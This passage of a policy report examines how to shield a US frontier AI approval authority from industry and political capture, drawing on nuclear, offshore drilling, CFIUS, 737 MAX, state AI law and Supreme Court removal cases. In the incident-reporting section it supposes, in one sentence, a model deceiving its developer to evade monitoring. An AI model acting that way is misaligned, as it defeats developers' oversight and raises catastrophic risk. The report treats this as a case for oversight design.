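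Critics also accuse the NRC of the opposite error. It licensed no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although weak demand and high costs had already led utilities to cancel many projects. In 2024 Congress told the agency to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Separating safety from promotion may remove one reason for false approvals, but it leaves the safety agency with little to lose from a false refusal.

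A more recent example is the Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced safety rules on them. The Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that some employees had accepted gifts from the industry. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. The next month, the inspector general reported that one of the service's inspectors had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. The department responded to the disaster by dividing the service into three units, for leasing, revenue and safety.

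The safety bureau got its own director and no longer had to raise money from drilling. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations and enforcement. The bureau still answered to the interior secretary. After President Trump ordered a review of offshore rules in 2017, the bureau relaxed parts of the well-safety rule it had written in response to the disaster. That may have been a lawful change of policy, but it shows that the split did little to protect the bureau from political direction. Neither the nuclear nor the offshore case is good evidence that capture fell, since nobody measured it before and after.

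All three AI bills in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Moving the regulator elsewhere would remove that conflict of interest, though officials who had worked at Commerce might bring its outlook with them.

### A committee that works in secret

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. It is probably the closest working model for a joint AI authority, because it judges commercial deals using classified evidence. The treasury secretary chairs it, and the other voting members come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and State, the US Trade Representative's office and the White House science office. The director of national intelligence assesses the threat but does not vote. Treasury, which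 generally welcomes investment, handles each case with another agency, often Defense or Justice, that looks for security risks.

A full review lasts up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. If the committee wants to stop a deal or cannot agree, the case goes to the president, who has 15 days to decide. A dissenting agency therefore cannot block a deal, but it can force the president to take responsibility. Most companies file voluntarily. A company that does not file may complete its purchase, but the government can order it to undo the deal years later.

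The deadline is less strict than it looks, because companies can withdraw and file again when time runs short, and they often prefer this to a refusal. Presidents rarely prohibit deals formally, partly because companies abandon those that officials tell them will fail. The secrecy rules protect business information and intelligence sources, but they make it hard for outsiders to see why similar deals have different outcomes.

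Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion bid for U.S. Steel showed how political the president's final decision can be. President Biden said in March 2024, before the committee had finished its review, that U.S. Steel should remain American-owned. In September officials let the companies refile, which moved the deadline past the November election. The committee could not agree, and Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump, who had also opposed the deal, ordered a new review and approved it in June, after Nippon Steel had promised more investment and given the government special rights over U.S. Steel. The new terms may justify the different result, but having nine voting members on the committee had not kept the decision from depending on one person.

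### A two-agency sign-off for frontier models

Executive Order 14409 already involves several agencies in reviewing frontier models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). But the NSA's director has the final say on which models qualify, so the order comes closer to having the agencies consult each other than to requiring them to agree. Agencies also have significant discretion over the criteria, according to Austin and Barsky's *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026). Nothing in the order stops a developer from releasing a model if the government has not finished its review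 within the 30 days it may have access.

The three agencies have different interests. CISA helps organisations fix flaws in their software, while the NSA also uses such flaws to gather intelligence and might value a model that finds them. The Treasury is concerned with banks. Because their interests differ, one agency could expose another's mistake or private agenda, but all three answer to the same president, who can settle any disagreement with an instruction.

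A binding system could pair CAISI with a testing office in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have powerful computers and staff with security clearances. Both would test for the same short list of extreme dangers, under rules like these:

- **Evidence:** Each office has its own legal right to the model and the developer's records. It designs its own tests and files its findings before seeing the other's.
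- **Budgets:** Congress funds the two offices through separate spending bills, and neither depends on fees from applicants.
- **Deadlines:** Both begin on the same day and have 45 days, plus one extension of 15 days for a stated reason. After that, one approval is enough if the other office has not answered. If neither has answered, the developer can ask a court to order a decision.
- **Disagreements:** An objection must identify the danger and the failed test. It blocks release for 90 days, and the office must persuade a court to extend it. No White House official has a casting vote.

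Coordination would still take time. Freeman and Rossi warn that giving one agency a veto over another can lead to long and expensive negotiations, although agencies that settle their differences early may save money later. In their example of a slow process, nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006 to coordinate permits for power lines on federal land, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. The Obama administration replaced that agreement with one that set timelines and had the agencies review each project together, using a single record.

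A single record would save time for AI developers too, but it would make both offices likely to miss the same problems. They could share a secure copy of the model and a document room while running separate tests. Freeman and Rossi describe a similar compromise between the EPA and the federal highway safety agency, which pooled data for joint rules on cars but kept their own computer models.

Requiring both offices to sign off should work fairly well against industry capture. A company would have to win over both, or win over one and make the other miss its deadline, perhaps by asking allies in Congress to cut its budget. Neither office could shut the other out as the OTS did to the FDIC. The main weakness is that both would depend on the developer to hand over the right model. Boeing's regulators missed a change made after their first review, so each office should check that the version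 on sale is the one it tested.

Political capture is harder to prevent. A commerce secretary with a grudge could use CAISI to hold up a model for 90 days, even if the Energy Department's office approved it. A president could order both offices to object, or to approve, and could dismiss their heads as far as the law allows. Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws requiring agencies to coordinate can partly insulate them from the president, in part because such laws make it less clear who answers to whom in the executive branch. Freeman and Rossi see coordination as an opportunity for presidents to shape policy to their own preferences, and the U.S. Steel case fits that view better. Still, a president who wanted a false refusal to last more than 90 days would need an office willing to name a failed test and defend that finding in court, and the other office might have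 a file showing that the model had passed.

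## State and foreign regulators as a second check

A US president can appoint the heads of two federal testing offices, but not California's attorney general or European Commission officials. These state and European officials answer to other voters or governments and are funded from other budgets, so a White House order that captures every federal reviewer does not bind them.

The earlier arithmetic shows how much a state or foreign regulator could help. Suppose two bodies must both approve a model, and each has a 0.2 chance of capture. If 30% of that risk comes from a common cause, as it might for two federal agencies, the chance that a company controls both is about 0.081. If the second body is a state or foreign one and only 10% of the risk comes from a common cause, the chance is 0.053. The second body probably helps more against a president than against the industry, because AI companies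 lobby in every capital and give every regulator much the same test results.

A state or foreign regulator can demand documents, investigate, fine a developer, close its own market to a model or publish a finding that contradicts the national authority's. Most of these powers help only when the national authority has wrongly approved a model. If the U.S. authority wrongly blocks one, no state or foreign regulator can allow its sale in the United States, though a published finding that the model is safe would make the refusal harder to defend.

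### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing. After the plane's second crash, in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, foreign regulators grounded it before the FAA did.

| Date | Who grounded the plane | Position of the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | China, then Indonesia | Affirmed that the plane was airworthy |
| March 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain, India, Turkey, the European Union and others | Maintained that it had no data showing the plane was unsafe |
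| March 13 | Canada, then the United States | Issued an emergency order |

After the Boeing 737 MAX crash in Ethiopia, China took 96 of the planes out of service on the first day. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, had no direct access to the investigation, but it suspended all MAX flights in Europe, including those by foreign airlines, from 19:00 UTC on March 12. It did so because it could not yet exclude similar causes for the two crashes (EASA, 2019). Canada's transport minister said, also on March 12, that he would still fly on the plane, then banned it the next day after receiving satellite tracking data. The FAA reversed itself and grounded the plane a few hours later, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*.

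A later inspector general's report, covered by The Jerusalem Post, found that some FAA engineers had recommended grounding the MAX because the crashes looked similar, but officials at headquarters and in Seattle chose not to. Boeing's chief executive had also told President Trump by telephone that the plane was safe. Neither those officials nor the president could stop Chinese or European regulators from acting.

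It is harder to say whether the foreign bans forced the FAA to act. The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), instead cites new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite data, which together pointed to a possible shared cause. The FAA might have acted on March 13 even without the bans.

The case also gives little reason to think that foreign regulators would catch a dangerous product before release. EASA certified the MAX in 2017, relying heavily on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, so both approvals rested on the same incomplete account of the flight-control software. Foreign regulators became a useful check only after the second crash. EASA then did more of its own testing and cleared the modified plane in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again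 until January 2023, during a long trade conflict with the United States, so safety may not have been the only reason for the delay.

A ban also protects people less when the product is an AI model. Barring a plane from European airspace prevents it from crashing in Europe, but someone elsewhere can still use a model barred from the European market to attack a European hospital's computers.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

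Three states have frontier AI laws, but none requires approval before a model is released. A developer in California may publish the required report on the day it releases a model, without waiting for an official to read it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws, which have very similar definitions and cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

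| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Publication | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
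| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Annual, from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for the New York date, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois audit date. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, while New York and Illinois require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them.

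Incident reporting may be the state laws' most useful check on a captured federal authority. Suppose Commerce approved a model and then kept quiet when the model deceived its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The developer would still have to report the incident to three states, and could be fined for a false report. The duty has gaps, because theft of the model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to actual harm, such as death or injury. But where the duty applies, state officials would have evidence that federal officials could not suppress.

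The published frameworks are less reliable. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal document, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. He is also doubtful about the Illinois audits, because developers will choose and pay their auditors and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed auditing rules. He therefore expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble.

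### The fight over federal preemption

Congress can preempt, or displace, state law on a subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then turned to an executive order. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, issued by the White House on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and made the states on that list ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. Agencies also had to consider withholding other grants from states that passed or enforced such laws.

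An executive order cannot repeal a state law. But every state receives federal money, so a president who controls that money can pressure all the states at once. This makes them less independent than their separate elections suggest.

The order also called for a federal law that would preempt state laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states should not regulate AI development, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, Biometric Update reported.

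The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act proposed a narrower version of the idea. For three years, states would be barred from making or enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, but they could still regulate how people use and sell AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said that the three frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards.

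Bullock thought the draft's federal rules were the best anyone had proposed, but that its preemption clause made the draft harmful overall. Courts would probably consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California sales ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Courts could strike down a state rule about selling AI by the same reasoning if developers could obey it only by changing how they train models. Bullock worried most that preemption would block stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

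The Institute for Security and Technology raised another objection, warning that Congress might remove state law years before the federal tests and assessors existed. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, supported the July FRONTIER Act but wanted state laws to stay until their replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. In September, 20 organisations asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

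By December the debate had turned against federal preemption of state AI laws. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. None has passed, and a final deal may need support from Republicans who want to restore preemption.

### One national rule or several

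Supporters of a single rule first point to the cost of having many. The December 2025 order warned that 50 different regimes would be especially hard on start-ups, and the sponsors quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) wanted to give developers one clear standard. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026) argues that experience with earlier digital technologies has already shown that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

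The patchwork of frontier safety laws is small so far. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says fears of a patchwork bear little resemblance to reality, because the states that have acted are in effect setting a national standard. A developer that reports every serious incident within 24 hours would meet the deadlines of all three laws, and the revenue thresholds exempt start-ups from the heaviest duties. Direct conflicts would become more likely if states wrote different technical standards, and they would be a serious problem if states set up their own approval gates. If ten states did so and each independently refused 5% of safe models, about 40% of safe models would be refused by at least one state.

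The argument from expertise is stronger. Bullock says that the federal government has orders of magnitude more resources for complex regulation than the states do, and that only it can handle the most sensitive national security work. Few state agencies could test a model for its ability to design a pathogen. That is a good reason to build up CAISI, but a state can check without a laboratory whether a company reported an incident or followed its own published plan.

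Most of the burden comes from having many rules, so Congress could set one minimum standard and let every state attorney general enforce it, much as Trahan's office described. Having many enforcers would protect against capture. But a captured Commerce Department could still weaken the standard through its regulations, so states would also need to keep their own power to demand documents and incident reports.

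### Europe and Britain as outside reviewers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much more legal power over AI developers than any American state has. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and the Act set August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over them. The Commission may demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, 200 times New York's highest fine for a single violation.

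The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws do, because its threshold is lower and the Commission can designate smaller models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. This gives officials more room for honest judgment, but also for political decisions that look like honest judgment. Since the Act does not require approval before release, the AI Office is in roughly the position EASA was in during March 2019. It can order a product off its own market while the American authority defends it.

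Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has technical skill but little legal power. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, who could withdraw access, and it cannot block a release. In late 2024 it tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI together with its American counterpart, now called CAISI. Joint work saves effort, but the institute would be a better check if its testers designed their own experiments.

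Both bodies also depend on Washington. The export-control order of June 12, 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Unless such an order exempted foreign government testers, it would lock them out of the model whose treatment they might want to question. The developer could face European penalties for refusing them access, but would face American penalties for granting it. A standing agreement giving allied governments' testers access would help, although a president who wanted to avoid scrutiny could withdraw from it.

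The White House can also use trade to pressure foreign regulators. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The European Commission also handles EU trade policy, so the officials who would restrict an American model work for the same institution that negotiates over those tariffs.

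### When the outside regulator is captured or lax

State governments have their own reasons to go easy on developers. California collects a lot of tax from AI companies and their shareholders. CSIS notes that California's governor vetoed a much stricter frontier bill in 2024 after strong industry opposition. In 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, then removed the requirement. New York's bill lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Legislators may have decided that qualified auditors did not exist yet. But the laws that passed mostly require what leading companies already did, which fits the worry that companies write the first draft of the rules.

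The same money can also influence state and federal politics. Leading the Future, the super PAC that favours light national rules, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first announced target when he ran for Congress. A governor might also use a state investigation to punish a lab that is close to a rival president. Fines of $1 million to $3 million limit the damage such a governor could do, but they also do little to deter a rich company when a governor enforces the law honestly.

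The risk that regulators will compete to be lax is smaller than the banking cases suggest. Countrywide could change its supervisor by changing its charter, but a developer with offices in San Francisco is still subject to the Illinois audit. The EU's data protection law has been more vulnerable, because it puts Ireland in charge of supervising the many American technology companies that have their European headquarters there. Critics have long called the Irish regulator slow to act. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by having the Commission supervise them.

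The risk of capture would return if one jurisdiction's approval automatically counted in another. Developers would apply first wherever the reviewers were most lenient, and every other regulator would accept the result, as EASA accepted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Regulators can share test data to save time, but each should keep the right to demand more tests and reach a different decision.

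## Commissions, staggered terms and protection from dismissal

For more than a century, Congress tried to give some federal regulators a little of the independence from the president that state officials have. It placed their powers in commissions whose members the president appointed but could dismiss only for misconduct or poor performance. Since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, Congress probably can no longer set up a body that approves or blocks AI models in this way.

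### The parts of a commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has the classic design for an independent commission. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the president appoints its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Until the Supreme Court's ruling, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

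When a commission has several members, a company or faction must win over a majority instead of one person. A limit on how many members can belong to one party leaves room for members who have a reason to publicise the majority's mistakes. Staggered terms keep a new president from replacing everyone at once. A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part in a decision, prevents one or two people from running the agency when seats are empty. Protection from dismissal lets members vote against the president's wishes and keep their jobs.

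Suppose, as in earlier examples, that an outside interest has a 0.2 chance of capturing any one member, independently of the rest. Its chance of capturing at least three of the five is then about 0.058. If 30% of each member's risk comes from a common cause, the chance rises to about 0.085, which is still less than half the risk for a single head. Since approving and refusing a model both take a majority, the commission reduces false approvals and false refusals equally. Most of this benefit is lost if a president can dismiss all five members, because one person can then put pressure on every vote.

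### How long a new president has to wait

If a commission has n seats and evenly staggered terms of T years, a term ends every T ÷ n years. To appoint the m members needed for a majority, a new president must wait between (m − 1) × T ÷ n and m × T ÷ n years, depending on how soon the first term ends.

| Design | A term ends every | Wait for a majority of the president's own appointees |
|---|---|---|
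| Five seats, five-year terms (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | 1 year | 2 to 3 years |
| Five seats, seven-year terms (FTC) | 1.4 years | About 3 to 4 years |
| Seven seats, fourteen-year terms (Federal Reserve) | 2 years | 6 to 8 years |
| Any of these, with dismissal at will | Whenever the president chooses | A day to remove opponents, longer to confirm replacements |

If every governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, served a full term, a one-term president would appoint two of the seven, which is short of a majority. But many leave early. If each governor has a one in ten chance of leaving early in any year, a president will fill about 3.7 seats in four years, on average.

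Presidents also inherit some members of their own party, so they usually gain control sooner than the table suggests. Neal Devins and David Lewis argued in "Not-So Independent Agencies" (2008) that as the parties polarised, commissioners became more loyal to the party that had chosen them. A president could expect resistance until their party held a majority and cooperation afterwards. Suppose a new president faces a five-member commission with three members from the other party, and one term ends each year in random order. The president has a 60% chance of gaining a majority with the first vacancy and a 90% chance of having one by the second.

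At the FTC in 2025, it would have taken less time than that. When President Trump took office, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned within weeks, as is customary, and the Senate then needed to confirm only one Republican to give the party control. Staggered terms would therefore delay a faction seeking control of an AI approval authority, but perhaps by only a few months.

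### The commission that favoured the railways

Removal protection does not stop a company from befriending a commissioner. The standard example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways and gave the same removal protection that the FTC later had. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to have the commission abolished. He wrote that it "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" and that its supervision was almost entirely nominal.

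Sixty years later, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in "The Marasmus of the ICC" (1952) that the commission had come to depend on the railways for political support and repaid them by favouring them over truckers and barge lines. Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) made a similar argument about commissions generally. Once the public lost interest in a new commission, the companies it regulated were often the only organised group still paying attention. A commission that kept its distance from the president also had no powerful ally against those companies.

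The record on whether protection from dismissal prevents capture is mixed. In 1911 the Interstate Commerce Commission refused the railways a general rate increase, which a captured body would probably have allowed. In the late 1970s it began opening trucking to competition under members President Carter had appointed, so presidential influence weakened an industry's hold. The FDA, whose head has never been protected from dismissal, kept thalidomide off the market against the applicant's wishes.

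Rachel Barkow argued in "Insulating Agencies" (2010) that removal protection is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent capture. She thought other features deserved more attention: secure funding, limits on officials' jobs in the industry, the power to collect and publish information, and state officials who can also enforce the law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission was formally independent, but it had a small budget, and the law limited what it could publish about a manufacturer's products. Barkow did see value in limiting how many commissioners can belong to one party, because a dissent from the minority can alert Congress and the public to a bad decision.

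All this evidence comes from case histories. Nobody has compared capture in otherwise similar agencies with and without removal protection. Congress may also have chosen commissions for the industries where it most feared political interference.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The legal basis for independent commissions was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court ruling. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without alleging any misconduct. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his back pay and won. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so Congress could restrict the president's power to dismiss its members.

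Humphrey was an awkward example of neutral expertise. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) cites a history of the FTC that describes Humphrey's close ties to north-western lumber interests, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Removal protection can shield a commissioner with close industry ties just as well as an honest one.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which were bound by the 1935 precedent. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three.

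Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the clause of the Constitution that gives "the executive Power" to one president. A president needs officers to help carry out the laws, and Roberts reasoned that a president can answer for their work only with the power to dismiss them. He also cited the debates of 1789, when the First Congress set up the first departments and treated removal as the president's own power. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them.

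The majority also denied that commissions are free of politics. It argued that an agency outside the president's control tends to become more obedient to Congress, and that voters then cannot tell whom to blame. That argument has some force for AI, because developers and their investors already spend heavily on congressional elections.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 ruling to build agencies, and she thought the elected branches should decide how to balance accountability against stability and impartiality. She also pointed out that party limits and fixed terms depend on removal protection, because without it a president can dismiss every member of the other party and cut short any term. The FTC had two commissioners left when the Court ruled.

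Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned that a president can now coordinate the powers of many agencies against a business "out of favor with the party in control of the White House".

The ruling directly covers only the FTC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress likely can no longer protect the members of any commission that exercises executive power from dismissal. The majority said that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. An authority that can forbid a company to release a model would almost certainly meet that definition.

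### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court left the Federal Reserve's protection in place. In August 2025 President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over alleged mortgage misstatements. The allegation was that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111-year history. The justices voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues.

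In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a Federal Reserve governor is entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so before dismissal. A social media post telling Cook to resign did not meet that standard. The cause must also show that the governor is unfit for the post, so a president may not use an accusation as cover for replacing a governor with someone "more congenial". The Court did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was true.

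Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, justified the different treatment by history. The founding generation set up the First Bank of the United States, and their successors set up the Second. Both banks had directors who answered mostly to private shareholders, because their founders feared that a government in control of money would sacrifice long-term stability to its immediate needs. The Federal Reserve continues that tradition. It sets its own budget and shares decisions on interest rates with regional banks that commercial banks own.

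A president facing an election might be just as tempted to rush an AI model into use or to block a critic's product. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should get this protection. The majority's answer depends on the age of the tradition, and AI approval has no eighteenth-century predecessor. Congress also could not safely solve the problem by giving the Federal Reserve the power to approve AI, because the majority declined to endorse adding regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

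The exception has narrow support even for the bank. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck down the governors' protection as well, and that the other three dissenters objected that the Court had decided too much at an early stage of the case.

### The dismissal of a nuclear regulator

A year before these rulings, a safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lost a member, Christopher Hanson, in this way. The law allowed the president to dismiss NRC members only for cause. Trump appointed Hanson in 2020, and President Biden made him chairman in 2021, according to NOTUS. The Senate confirmed him again in 2024 for a term ending in 2029.

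On May 23, 2025, Trump signed executive orders to speed up nuclear power, one of which called for reform of the NRC. Three weeks later, Hanson received an e-mail that ended his position immediately and gave no reason, as NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reported. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

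The president had a lawful aim, since critics had long accused the NRC of refusing or delaying safe reactors. But groups on both sides objected to the dismissal. The Union of Concerned Scientists called it an attack on the agency's independence in *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025). The American Nuclear Society (2025), which wants more reactors, said that arbitrarily removing commissioners creates uncertainty that could delay new reactors.

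Hanson's dismissal does not prove that the NRC was captured, which would require evidence that its decisions then moved away from the safety purpose in its statute. The most likely effect is on the members who stayed, who now know they could be fired for voting against the White House. Such pressure is hard to detect from outside because a commissioner who approves a reactor out of fear will give the same technical reasons as one who believes it is safe.

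### What Congress could still give an AI regulator

Congress could still create an AI commission with fixed terms, but the terms would do very little to protect its members from dismissal. The Supreme Court has said that a term without removal protection limits how long an official can serve but doesn't guarantee that they will serve that long. Custom can sometimes protect members when the statute doesn't. The statute for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never formally protected its members from removal, yet presidents and courts generally treated them as if it did. A new AI commission would have no such custom.

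*Slaughter* did not strike down party limits, and unless a court does, they still restrict whom the president may appoint. But they do not require the president to appoint anyone from the other party, so a five-seat commission limited to three members from one party could consist of three Republicans and two empty seats.

The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes as ways around this. If an approval needed four votes out of five, a president whose party held three seats would need a vote from outside the party. The law would have to require four votes even when seats were empty. Otherwise, the president could dismiss the minority members and let the rest decide.

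Congress would also have to decide whether it feared forced approvals or forced refusals more. If each member of a five-member commission has an independent 0.2 chance of being captured, requiring four votes for approval instead of three cuts the chance of a forced approval from 0.058 to 0.007. But a captor then needs only two members to block a safe model, so the chance of a forced refusal rises to 0.263.

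Dismissal at will makes the refusal problem worse, because a president could stop every approval by dismissing two members and not replacing them. In January 2025 the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers, lost its quorum when Trump dismissed one of its members, and it could not decide cases for most of that year. The loss of a quorum would keep new AI models off the market if the law treated silence as refusal, and would let developers release any model if it treated silence as approval. The law should therefore specify what happens to pending models when the commission cannot vote, for instance by sending urgent cases to a court.

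Congress could also require the commission to send it test results and dissents directly, so that a president who dismissed a member could not suppress that member's findings. Rules requiring a president to give reasons for a dismissal have a poor record. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons required by law. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

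Separate funding is on firmer legal ground. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement under which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual spending bills. That protects an agency from a hostile committee in Congress, but it left the bureau exposed to the president, whose acting director declined to request the next instalment in February 2025. An AI commission would therefore need funding that arrives without anyone having to request it.

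Removal protection is safest in a body that only informs Congress. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work if they exercise no executive power. The Government Accountability Office is one example. Its head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. A similar office could test frontier models and publish the results, which would expose unjustified approvals and refusals, but it could not block a release. It is also unclear whether it could force a developer to hand over a model. The majority treated gathering information for Congress as outside executive power, but it counted investigating businesses to enforce the law among the FTC's executive functions. The office might therefore have to rely on congressional subpoenas or developers' consent.

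The Court also left open whether judges of specialised tribunals, such as the Tax Court, can keep their protection from dismissal. Congress might give such a tribunal the final say on blocking a model, while an ordinary agency ran the tests and brought the case. The protection would cover the judges, but the president could still stop the agency from bringing a case against a dangerous model.

### Where the law still guarantees independence

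European Union law treats data protection regulators in almost the opposite way. The EU's treaties require that independent authorities oversee the use of personal data, and a government may dismiss their members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that German states could not supervise how their data regulators oversaw private companies, because even the risk of political influence compromised the regulators' independence. It thought parliaments and courts could still hold the regulators to account.

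Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term nearly three years early by abolishing his office at the end of 2011 and creating a new authority with a different head. The Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law. By then the commissioner had been out of office for more than two years, so even a strong guarantee against dismissal may not help in time if a government wants to influence one urgent decision about an AI model.

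The Commission's AI Office does not have the same protection, and no treaty requires the regulator of frontier models to be independent. EU legislators could write similar dismissal rules for a separate AI authority. These would protect it from any one national government, but legislators could later repeal them. Protection from dismissal would not ensure strict enforcement, since the Irish data regulator already has it and critics call that regulator slow.

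## Independent boards and licensed private verifiers

Outsiders can check an approval authority without sharing its power to decide. An independent board publicly gives the authority a second opinion, and the authority still has its own evidence if the board fails. A licensed private verifier does the testing that the authority relies on, so the government may never learn that a model is dangerous if the verifier fails.

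### How the FDA uses outside experts

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees of doctors, statisticians and other specialists from outside the agency. When a decision is difficult, the FDA can put its questions to a committee at a public meeting. The agency and the company release their briefing papers beforehand, each presents its case, and patients may speak. The members then vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the vote doesn't bind the FDA.

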